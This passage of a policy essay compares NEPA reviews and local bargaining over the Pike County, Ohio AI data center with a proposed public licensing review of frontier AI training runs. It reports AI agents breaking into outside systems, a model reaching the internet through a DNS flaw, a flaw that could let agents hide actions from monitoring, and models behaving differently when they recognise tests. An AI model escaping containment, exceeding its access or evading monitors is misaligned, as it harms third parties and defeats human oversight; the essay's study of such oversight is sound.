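Most of the statistical evidence comes from federal regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and issues a final rule, so researchers can compare the two texts. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) makes this comparison using about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but showed no such tendency toward other commenters. This may be because companies can pay for the technical evidence an agency needs to justify a change.

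These results may not hold for NEPA, where comments often concern one local area that a farmer may know better than any company's lawyer. Making the same comparison would require both a draft and a final EIS, but the draft is now optional, so outsiders will not always have both.

One of the largest NEPA comment campaigns ended in a stricter rule than the agency first proposed. In 2000 the Forest Service published a draft EIS on banning new roads in undeveloped parts of the national forests. It received more than 1.6 million comments over the whole process, most of them favoring strong protection, and the final rule of January 2001 also banned most logging in those areas. But President Clinton had asked for the plan, and his administration sympathized with the commenters. Commenters probably succeed most easily when they push an agency further in a direction it already favors.

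Agencies do not count comments as votes, so one useful fact can matter more than a hundred thousand form letters. The people who warned Los Alamos National Laboratory about wildfires succeeded because the laboratory could act on the warning without giving up its mission. Residents who simply don't want a project are asking for something the agency has no duty to give them, and the evidence suggests they are unlikely to get it.

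### What residents can gain without a veto

Defenders of NEPA can reply that it makes agencies disclose information that elected officials, journalists and voters can then use, and that Congress never designed it to let neighbors decide. At Buck Canyon, residents learned of the wetlands permit from a television station that had requested the file. Boulder City drew the material for its appeal from the land bureau's own checklist.

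The threat of a lawsuit can also turn a hearing into a negotiation. In 2004 a coalition of community groups, unions and school districts near Los Angeles International Airport agreed not to challenge the airport's expansion plan. In return they got benefits that supporters valued at about $500 million, including soundproofing, job training and air pollution studies. The plan needed review under both NEPA and California's environmental law. The groups could not veto it, but they could sue, and the airport wanted to avoid years in court.

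BAAJA reduces that kind of leverage in NEPA cases, because a developer that can keep building during a lawsuit has much less reason to pay to settle it.

Giving each locality a veto, as critics might propose, would let residents refuse a project, but it would deny a say to other people the project affects. A data center's customers may live elsewhere, and so may the people who breathe the exhaust from its power plant or pay for new transmission lines. A few hundred voters could block a project that would benefit millions of people elsewhere. A township could also approve a project, collect the payments and leave most of the harm to the township downwind. And if officials judged a town's wishes by who came to the meeting, as in Massachusetts, a minority of older homeowners could hold the veto.

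The Energy Department has tried to reconcile a national need with local consent in its search for a place to keep nuclear waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 and overrode the state's formal objection in 2002, but Nevada kept fighting and the repository never opened. A federal commission recommended in 2012 that the government look for willing communities instead. In 2023 the department awarded about $26 million to 13 groups to work with communities on what consent should mean for a temporary storage site. No community had agreed to host one by January 2026, when the department invited states to express interest in much broader nuclear campuses that could include waste disposal. This approach gives weight to a community's refusal, but it had not produced a federal site 14 years after the commission's advice.

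### Pike County's bargain

Pike County, Ohio, is negotiating over the PORTS Technology Campus, a huge AI complex planned in and around the former Portsmouth enrichment plant. These talks are separate from the federal environmental review, which was unfinished as of early December 2026.

Federal officials announced the project at the site on 20 March 2026. Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh said that day that he had not "heard anything negative from the community" (Donaldson, *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio*, 2026). Days earlier, rural Ohioans had filed a petition for a statewide ban on very large data centers (AP, *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants*, 2026).

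Walsh may have been right about the immediate area. In July the developer, SB Energy, held an open house about the power plant. More than 100 people came, and Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant* found no sign of organized opposition. Gina Doyle, who lives about three miles away and opposes the project, said almost everyone had worked at the old plant or was close to someone who had, and wanted the site redeveloped. Terri Slater, another opponent, thought the area was too poor to turn away what other places would refuse. Many residents said they were only beginning to grasp the size of the project, so their silence should not be read as consent.

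The county and the company began negotiating that same month. They finished a non-binding term sheet at 1:30 a.m. on 18 November, and the county commissioners approved it later that day. The presiding commissioner said the board had never seen the whole document before, according to Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*. The public comment session took place six days after the vote.

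The Pike County (2026) term sheet lists payments that would total roughly $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion if the company builds all 17 planned data center buildings.

| Payment | Amount for 17 buildings | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in place of property tax | $1.5 billion | Each building is exempt from property tax for 15 years |
| Upfront capital | $300 million in three parts | A new county port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax |
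| Guaranteed sales tax | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion over 15 years | Still under discussion |
| Project coordination fund | Up to $6 million | Covers documented local costs caused by the project |

The totals depend heavily on the number of buildings. Of the $1.5 billion in place of property tax, the company would owe only $120 million whether or not any building operates. The rest is about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. If the company built only the two data center buildings covered by the current federal permit review, this payment would come to about $282 million over 15 years, less than a fifth of the advertised sum. To judge whether the offer is generous, residents also need to know what the company would owe without the exemption.

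About 100 people attended the session on 24 November, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). John Oberle, a lawyer for the county, told them that "nothing has been decided". Speakers had three minutes each and raised contamination, family illness, water and noise. Reports differ on how long the session lasted. Buckeye Country gives 6:30 to about 8:15. *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026) puts it at more than three and a half hours, citing a local outlet that had reviewed a full recording. Residents spoke for more than three hours, according to that outlet's own report, *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026).

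Oberle also described the guaranteed sales tax as at least $150 million a year. The term sheet gives $100 million to $150 million, and only if all 17 buildings are running. A resident who relied on the presentation would have come away with too favorable an impression.

Oberle's assurance was legally accurate, because the term sheet is not binding and a final agreement must come back to the commissioners. Vina Colley, a former electrician at the plant who now leads a local safety group, pointed out that the board could still protect residents before it signed. But the county had settled on a preferred deal before hearing from the public, which is what critics of NEPA complain about. Residents are still at the consultation stage of Arnstein's ladder, though the county government has reached partnership with the company.

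Residents near a data center campus in Ohio may get more influence over how its community fund is spent than over whether to host the campus, which they don't vote on. OpenAI, the planned tenant, added $40 million to SB Energy's existing $40 million fund, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. OpenAI says local priorities such as schools and health care will shape its contribution.

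### Bargaining without the power to refuse

A county's strongest bargaining tool in these talks is usually its power to grant a tax break. Commissioners in neighboring Scioto County, who are considering a tax break for a different data center, stressed that they do not control the land, zoning or permits. "We are not deciding whether a data center comes to Scioto County," one said, according to Scioto County Daily News' *data center debate draws another full house as commissioners double down*.

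Callaway County, Missouri, cannot stop a data center planned by the company Crusoe and has no zoning rules that apply, but it still obtained concessions. KBIA's *'The wild, wild west'* (2026) reports that, in return for a tax bill up to 80 percent lower, Crusoe has agreed to provide about $20 million for community projects and to install a closed-loop cooling system, which can use up to 70 percent less water than the cheaper alternative. Jessica Slisz, who organizes a local volunteer group, had not wanted the data center. Because the county could not refuse it, she came to see the agreement as "our way to kind of stick our finger in there".

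Slisz's group is better off with the agreement than without one, but accepting it is weak evidence of consent. A buyer who could walk away shows by signing that they want the purchase. Slisz's neighbors would get the data center either way, so their support shows only that they prefer it with better cooling.

Some local governments can block data centers, at least temporarily. In August 2026, a township, a city and a county in the Athens area of southeastern Ohio all declared moratoriums on them within a single week, the Athens County Independent reports. Residents had crowded local meetings there in July, and the officials they spoke to were willing to act.

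### Who can refuse what in Pike County

In Pike County, several bodies have power over parts of the project. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | What it can refuse | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Pike County commissioners | The final agreement and the tax breaks they control | Approved a non-binding term sheet |
| Ohio Power Siting Board | The gas power plant | Set a hearing for 10 December |
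| Army Corps of Engineers | Permission to fill streams and wetlands on private land | Expected to finish by 29 January 2027 |
| Energy Department | Use of federal land, as far as its lease still allows | Has leased 189 acres |
| Nearby landowners | The sale of their own land | At least one couple has refused an offer |
| Residents as a group | Nothing | Can comment, testify, sue and vote |

If the commissioners refused to sign, the campus would become more expensive, but that would not by itself forbid construction. If the Corps refused its permit, the developer might redesign the buildings to avoid the wetlands. None of the bodies in the table has to decide whether the whole campus should exist.

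The Ohio Power Siting Board has the clearest power to refuse. Any power plant of 50 megawatts or more needs its approval, and its spokesman said in New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio* that state authority still applies to the project even though it involves federal land. The board also applies a test that NEPA lacks. According to *Nuclear Siting Process In Ohio* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright, the board must find that a plant does the least environmental harm that available technology and the economics of the alternatives allow, and that it serves the public interest.

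The board's hearing on 10 December, at Piketon High School, concerns a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant on about 776 acres that would supply the data center directly. Residents can give sworn testimony there, and the board takes further evidence before it decides. Citing the board's announcement, O'Connell reports in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing* that the board has no authority over the data center itself. A resident could persuade the board to refuse the plant, and the campus would then need another source of power, but the board could not act on her objections to the computers.

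She would also need a lot of time. The developer has proposed a second gas plant of up to 5 gigawatts, with its own public meetings. AEP Ohio, a utility, is studying a high-voltage line to the site and has written to landowners in neighboring Ross County, where farmers have asked whether the utility could take land by eminent domain. They may have to live with the line, but the payments in the term sheet go to Pike County.

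Ohio gives local people more power over solar farms than over gas plants. Two local representatives join the Ohio Power Siting Board to vote on solar and wind projects, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. A 2021 state law also gave county commissioners authority over where these projects can go, according to CCAO, the county commissioners' association. No local representative votes on a gas plant. In June 2026 the board rejected a 180-megawatt solar farm because unanimous opposition from local governments and overwhelming public opposition outweighed its benefits, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant*. On 19 November it approved two gas plants for data centers elsewhere in the state, bringing the number under construction for that purpose to ten, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio approves two major natural gas power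 plants for data centers*.

The solar decision shows that public testimony can defeat a project when the deciding body has the power to reject it and local governments agree with the residents. In Pike County, the commissioners are negotiating payments from the developer, so opponents of the gas plant are unlikely to have the county government's support.

### Polls and a RAND exercise

Nobody has shown what most people in Pike County want. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 75 percent of 1,000 likely Ohio voters said they would oppose a data center in their community. An earlier national poll, by the news site Heatmap in September 2025, found opinion almost evenly split. The two polls covered different populations, so they do not measure a trend, and a statewide figure may not hold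 in a county that lost a major employer and wants the jobs back.

Pollsters also ask about data centers in general, usually without mentioning the payments, power plant or cooling system that a real proposal would include. A well-informed local vote would be better evidence of consent, but the residents who lost the vote would still have to live with the result.

The federal government has its own reason to care about opposition. For *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026), the research organization RAND ran a workshop in which 14 participants from government and industry worked through a scenario where a data center faced local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes after the federal government had approved it. RAND concluded that these conflicts could grow into overlapping legal, political and security crises that threatened the project. It recommended formal guidelines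 for partnerships between agencies and companies, covering engagement at each site, security, the division of risk and the eventual removal of the buildings.

This was a planning exercise, so it doesn't show how likely such a crisis is. RAND's summary lists only federal and industry participants. People who would run or regulate the site had to imagine what its neighbors would do, and they treated opposition as a danger to manage. A resident taking part might have asked whether the government should drop the site.

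### People far from the computers

If every adult in Pike County read a full study of the campus and 90 percent then voted for it, the vote would be strong evidence that the county accepted the noise, the traffic and the gas plant. It would not show consent from somebody in another state whose hospital lost its records in a cyberattack planned with a model trained there, or from people abroad who caught a disease that somebody had designed with the model's help.

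Local consent works reasonably well for a factory because the people who live beside it bear much of the risk. Most of the people exposed to a dangerous model live nowhere near the computers that trained it, and few will know where it was trained. The commitments SB Energy has discussed with the county concern jobs, quality of life, the local environment, power and infrastructure. County officials have good reason to bargain over these things because they understand them and their voters will notice the results. But the officials have neither the expertise nor the mandate to accept a model's risks on behalf of everyone else.

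A moratorium does not protect distant people much either. If Athens County keeps a data center out, the company can train the same model in another county, and the risk to a hospital in Chicago does not change.

In principle, anyone in the country can answer a request for comments under NEPA, even if they live far from the project. But if a nurse at that Chicago hospital wrote to the Corps about cyberattacks, her comment would have little effect, because the Corps is deciding whether a company may fill streams in Ohio.

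## What would a comparable review of a frontier training run look like?

In early December 2026, no US law required a public review of a frontier training run before it began, and the nurse in Chicago had no better agency to write to. AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress, but Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

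As a thought experiment, suppose Congress kept the steps of a NEPA review but extended them to cover any serious harm a model might cause, not only effects on the physical environment.

### Why the review would have to come before training

A review just before a model's release could come too late, although it would be easier because testers could examine the finished product. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reached other organizations' computers before any release. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test.

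Another incident happened during training on 20 September, when a research model got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates web addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

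An advance review might have missed the DNS flaw, but outsiders can find problems of this kind. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI has since concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that companies should train frontier models without any live internet access. A reviewer could have proposed that before the summer's runs began.

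### What would trigger the review, and who would run it

If Congress followed NEPA closely, a federal contract or some other government decision would trigger the review, and a company could avoid it by turning down government work. To cover every developer, Congress could instead require a license for any training run above a set amount of computing. California and New York use this measure in their AI safety laws, with a threshold of 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

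A company can estimate how much computing a training run will use, so it would know in advance whether it needed a license. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using rewards for completing tasks. That makes it harder for a company to stay under the threshold by segmenting its training.

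The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, because companies keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. But nobody can test a model before it exists. A workable law could use computing to decide who needs a license, and test results during the run to decide when the review must reopen.

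The agency in charge must be able to refuse the license. Otherwise a court could reason, as the Supreme Court did in the Mexican trucks case, that the agency cannot prevent the harm and so need not study it. The Energy Department has the computers, scientists and long experience with secrets for the review, but it also leases land to AI developers and trains its own models. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A separate licensing agency would avoid that conflict.

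### Purpose, alternatives and effects

A company might apply to train a model with five times the threshold amount of computing and state its purpose as building the world's most capable model by the end of the year. If the agency accepted that wording, it could rule out a smaller or later run as an alternative without studying it, because neither would meet the purpose. The agency should therefore define the purpose by what the model is for, such as writing software or designing drugs. It could then compare the company's plan with at least four alternatives.

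| Alternative | Main question for the review |
|---|---|
| No run | What benefits would people lose, and would another company train a similar model anyway? |
| A later run | What safety work could the company finish in the meantime? |
| A smaller run | Could a less capable model do most of the intended work? |
| The same run with stronger containment | How much would isolation and monitoring cost, and what would they prevent? |

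Companies already choose some of these alternatives voluntarily. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A review would require a company to explain publicly why it chose a delay of six weeks rather than a longer one, such as six months.

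The no-run alternative is the hardest to judge. If a competitor will soon train a similar model, refusing one license prevents much less harm than it appears to. That argument is weaker when every domestic competitor needs the same license, but it still applies to developers abroad.

To decide which effects to review, the agency could start with California's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover job losses, so Congress would have to decide whether to add them.

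The review should study harm during training separately from harm after release. During training, the danger depends mostly on what the model can access and how quickly somebody can stop it. After release, it also depends on who uses the model and on safeguards that the company may not have designed yet.

### Comment, decision and supplement

At the scoping stage, the agency would publish the approximate size of the run, its planned date, the tools the model will use and the proposed containment measures. The public would have 30 days to suggest effects and alternatives. The nurse's letter about hospital records would now be relevant, as would advice from companies such as Hugging Face that run the systems an escaped agent might attack.

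The agency would then publish a draft with the secret parts removed, take comments again, and decide whether to refuse the license, grant it, or grant it with conditions such as no internet access. It would give its reasons and answer the main objections in a record of decision.

One license for the whole process would be a mistake, because under NEPA an agency has no duty to supplement its study once it has no decision left to make, even if it learns something alarming. The new law could require separate permission for pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use and release. OpenAI already does something like this internally by requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

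The agency would have to supplement its review if the model turned out more capable than expected, gained new tools or got past its containment. Training should stop while the agency writes the supplement. Congress would have to depart from BAAJA here, because BAAJA makes it hard for agencies to reopen permits. It would also have to depart from BAAJA on lawsuits. If a court gave the agency 180 days to fix a poor review while the license stayed in force, the company could finish many runs before the agency corrected the review.

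### Can anyone predict what the model will do?

The first objection to such a review is that developers do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives some idea of what they can predict. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth as much computation. It also predicted fairly well how the model would do on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on one reasoning test, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

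The loss forecast matters because OpenAI wants to use a closely related measure in safety rules. On 30 November 2026 it proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds and that a developer show it has enough safeguards before crossing one. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and the formula is simple:

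perplexity = e^(average loss)

A company that can forecast its loss can also forecast its perplexity, so an agency could learn before the run roughly whether the run will cross a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Those techniques account for much of recent agents' usefulness and some of the danger they pose.

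The best reply to the objection is that a reviewer does not need an exact forecast. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when a company wants a site approved before it has picked a reactor. They let the company describe an envelope of limits on size, heat and emissions that any reactor it later picks must stay within, and they review the site using those limits. For a training run, the agency could assume that the model will be considerably better at hacking than the company expects, and ask whether the containment would still hold. If tests during the run showed abilities outside the envelope, the company would have to stop and request a supplement to the review.

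This works only if the tests are reliable, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. For this reason, OpenAI has recommended that developers track how often models recognize tests and set levels of recognition that would block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An envelope is also more useful for containment than for misuse after release, which depends on what thousands of strangers think of doing.

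### How far AI could advance during a review

Even an accurate review could be out of date by the time the agency finished it. One way to measure the problem is the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows during a review by this factor:

growth = 2^(length of review ÷ doubling time)

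With a doubling time of four months, the length of tasks the best model can do would grow 64-fold during a two-year EIS and 8-fold during a one-year EA. If the best model could do two-hour tasks when the agency began its EIS, the best model at the end could do 128-hour tasks, which would take a person more than three working weeks.

| Length of review | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
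|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 17-fold | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 295-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |

The results depend heavily on which estimate of the doubling time one uses. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, although it used the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June.

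None of these rates is certain to continue, and a 64-fold longer horizon does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. The tasks are also mostly software work, so they are a poor guide to how quickly models are improving at biology.

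The calculation also assumes that the review does not slow frontier development. If every US developer had to wait two years for a license, the horizon would probably grow much more slowly, because nobody in the country could legally train the next model. That delay would amount to a pause, which Congress might want but should choose deliberately rather than get because an agency was short of staff.

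### One review for the program, and a short update for each run

The agency could avoid most of that delay by separating the issues that change quickly from those that don't. A programmatic review would cover the questions that all frontier runs share: how models have escaped in the past, which kinds of containment work, how to test for dangerous abilities, and what evidence a developer must supply. The agency would work on this review continuously, whether or not anyone had applied for a license.

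Each run would then need only an update, which might take 60 days. The company would describe how the run differs from what the programmatic review assumed, such as more computing, new tools or a new training method. In 60 days the task horizon grows about 1.4-fold if it doubles every four months and 1.2-fold if it doubles every seven. Part of that time need not delay the run, because a company could apply while still preparing its data.

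The programmatic review itself would have to expire quickly. BAAJA lets agencies rely on one for ten years, which would be 30 doublings at the four-month rate, or a factor of about a billion. That extrapolation is too long to be believable, but a ten-year-old study of AI containment would still be too outdated to rely on. A one-year limit makes more sense, with earlier expiry if any model exceeds the abilities the study assumed.

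Short updates could become a formality, like the land bureau's reuse of its solar farm study at Boulder City. The law could guard against this by listing the changes that always require a full review. For example, a run should require a full review if its model would control laboratory equipment for the first time.

### What the company can keep secret

A developer would object that publishing its plans would help competitors copy its methods and spies steal its model. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, such as training methods and the layout of the security system. Outsiders can still comment usefully if they know whether the model can reach the internet, who can stop it and what happened in earlier tests.

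A review could start from existing California law, which lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The reviewing agency would need that full version before it made its decision.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange secret reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials could then spot a weak argument, though the public still could not read the reports.

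The agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026 are a more detailed model. OpenAI can ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. A licensing law could require similar terms.

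### Who knows enough to check the developer?

The company that trains a model knows far more about it than any agency does. An official reviewing a dam can hire a hydrologist to measure the river, but an official reviewing a training run cannot examine the unreleased model, its training data or its monitoring logs unless the developer gives her access. She also has to compete with AI companies for the few people who could interpret this material.

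The best comparable review would put outside experts inside the company. OpenAI's assessors can see some of the material its researchers see, including source code, training data and versions of the model saved during training. Apollo is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI gives access according to what each evaluation needs, so it keeps some control over what the assessors can look for.

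It also matters whether anyone checks the repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. Under a licensing law, the agency could require verification before the next stage of training.

Congress could place the burden of proof on the developer, which knows more than the agency does. Under NEPA, an agency that lacks important information can often say so and approve the project. With the burden on the developer, the agency would instead refuse the license until the developer supplied the information. The developer would then have a reason to share what it knows, but it could still present the evidence selectively, so the agency would also need its own experts.

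### What the rules already require before training

Existing rules on frontier AI include several parts of this procedure, but most apply when a company releases a model or starts using it internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but state law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

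SB 53 does not require an assessment of a particular training run before it starts. But a company must follow its own framework, so a promise about training in that framework could be enforceable. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Because companies write their own frameworks, a company that makes specific promises may take on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises.

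New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also requires registration and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York also has a new oversight office with the power to write rules. That office could perhaps ask for more information about training.

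Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These amounts are tiny for a company spending billions of dollars on data centers. A similar law in Illinois adds independent audits from the start of 2027.

The EU acts somewhat earlier. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission does not approve the training run in advance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the act. Companies that sign it adopt a safety framework, run lighter tests at set points during development and submit a full report before putting the model on the European market. They must also consider at least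 every six months whether reports on their most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) went further, arguing that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear power and aviation have long used them. Unlike an EIS, a safety case has to include an argument that the danger is acceptable, but it does not normally compare the project with alternatives such as waiting.

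卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI would review a training run. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report identifying any flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case's argument. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

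These checks are stronger than NEPA's, but OpenAI's own leaders, who also want the model, would run most of them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so pretraining could begin without a safety case. OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases, with oversight by a committee of its foundation's board, but it can change the process at any time.

| Rule | Duty before training | Who checks | Who can challenge it |
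|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A general framework, but no assessment of the run | State officials receive reports | The attorney general, while the public can report incidents |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus registration | A new state office | The attorney general |
| EU act and code | Notification, possibly before training ends, and a framework | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, after complaints from companies that build on the model or alerts from a scientific panel |
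| OpenAI's guidelines | A safety case before reinforcement learning | Company leaders, a board committee and auditors | Nobody outside the company has a right to |

The nurse could not sue over a poor risk assessment under any of these rules. Before New York amended its act in March 2026, Mondaq noted that the act gave private citizens no right to enforce it. Under NEPA she would at least have a chance in court if she could show standing, although a judge might find the risk of a future cyberattack too speculative.

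Amodei's proposals of 30 November come closest to a license. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for federal legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The assessments would come before a company trained or internally deployed an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that government agencies or licensed private testers would do the testing, and that the government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards.

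He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. An agency could use that time to complete the short update for the next run. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would be too short for public comment.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Its supporters would see a review as a way to approve something nobody should build. A review makes sense only if some runs are acceptable, but a law could ban runs above a threshold and require reviews for those below it.

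### Duties stronger than NEPA's

A training-run law copied from NEPA would let the agency describe a serious danger, name a cheap way to reduce it and then not require it. By contrast, under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970, a state or local agency may not approve a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible alternative or mitigation measure would substantially reduce them. If serious harm remains, the agency can approve the project only if it explains in writing, with supporting evidence, why the benefits outweigh that harm. It must also monitor whether the developer carries out the mitigation.

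Applied to AI, this substantive duty would matter most for containment. If the review found that disconnecting a training system from the internet would prevent most escapes and slow the run by 2 percent, the agency would have to require the disconnection. The duty would help less where nobody knows a reliable fix, as with some forms of misalignment. An agency that wanted to approve a run could also cite the benefits of beating China, but it would have to show that this particular run was likely to produce them.

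CEQA also shows that a stronger duty can be used to obstruct projects. Opponents of new development have used the law to delay housing as well as factories. In 2023 a state appeals court held up a student housing project in Berkeley partly because the university had not studied the noise of student parties, and the legislature had to change the law. AI developers would reasonably fear similar suits. A narrow list of harms, like the one in SB 53, would prevent many such suits.

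The Netherlands has a different remedy for biased studies. Since the 1980s an independent commission has reviewed the quality of Dutch environmental impact reports. It assembles experts for each case, excludes people with a stake in the project and publishes its advice. The experts judge whether the report contains the information needed for a decision, and leave the decision to the government. Dutch law requires this review for many plans, but since 2024 it has generally been optional for authorities deciding on a single project.

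A similar commission could examine each programmatic review and the most important updates for single runs. It would have no veto, but an agency that ignored its published warning would find its decision harder to defend in court. The National Research Council's criticism of the Boston laboratory study had that effect. Independent experts would be hard to find because many people who understand frontier training work for the developers, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. The commission would therefore have to pay well and recruit from universities and other countries.

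Nuclear licensing gives outsiders the most power to test the evidence. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a reactor might affect can request a hearing before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides on a license. They must raise a specific dispute and support it with facts or expert opinion. A board, usually of one lawyer and two technical experts, hears the evidence. The company must prove that it meets the safety rules, and the commission can refuse the license.

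A hearing like this would suit a dispute over whether a containment system works, because the developer's engineers would have to answer questions from experts on the other side. The board could hear secret evidence in a closed session, open only to people who had agreed to protect it. But the process is slow. The license for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took almost four years from application to approval, although the hearing was only part of that.

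A full hearing for every run would therefore bring back the delay that the short updates are meant to avoid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoided the same problem with its table on nuclear waste. An AI agency could hold its hearing on the yearly programmatic review, where experts could challenge the assumptions behind all the runs. For a single run, it would hear only objections that the run differed from those assumptions in a way that mattered.
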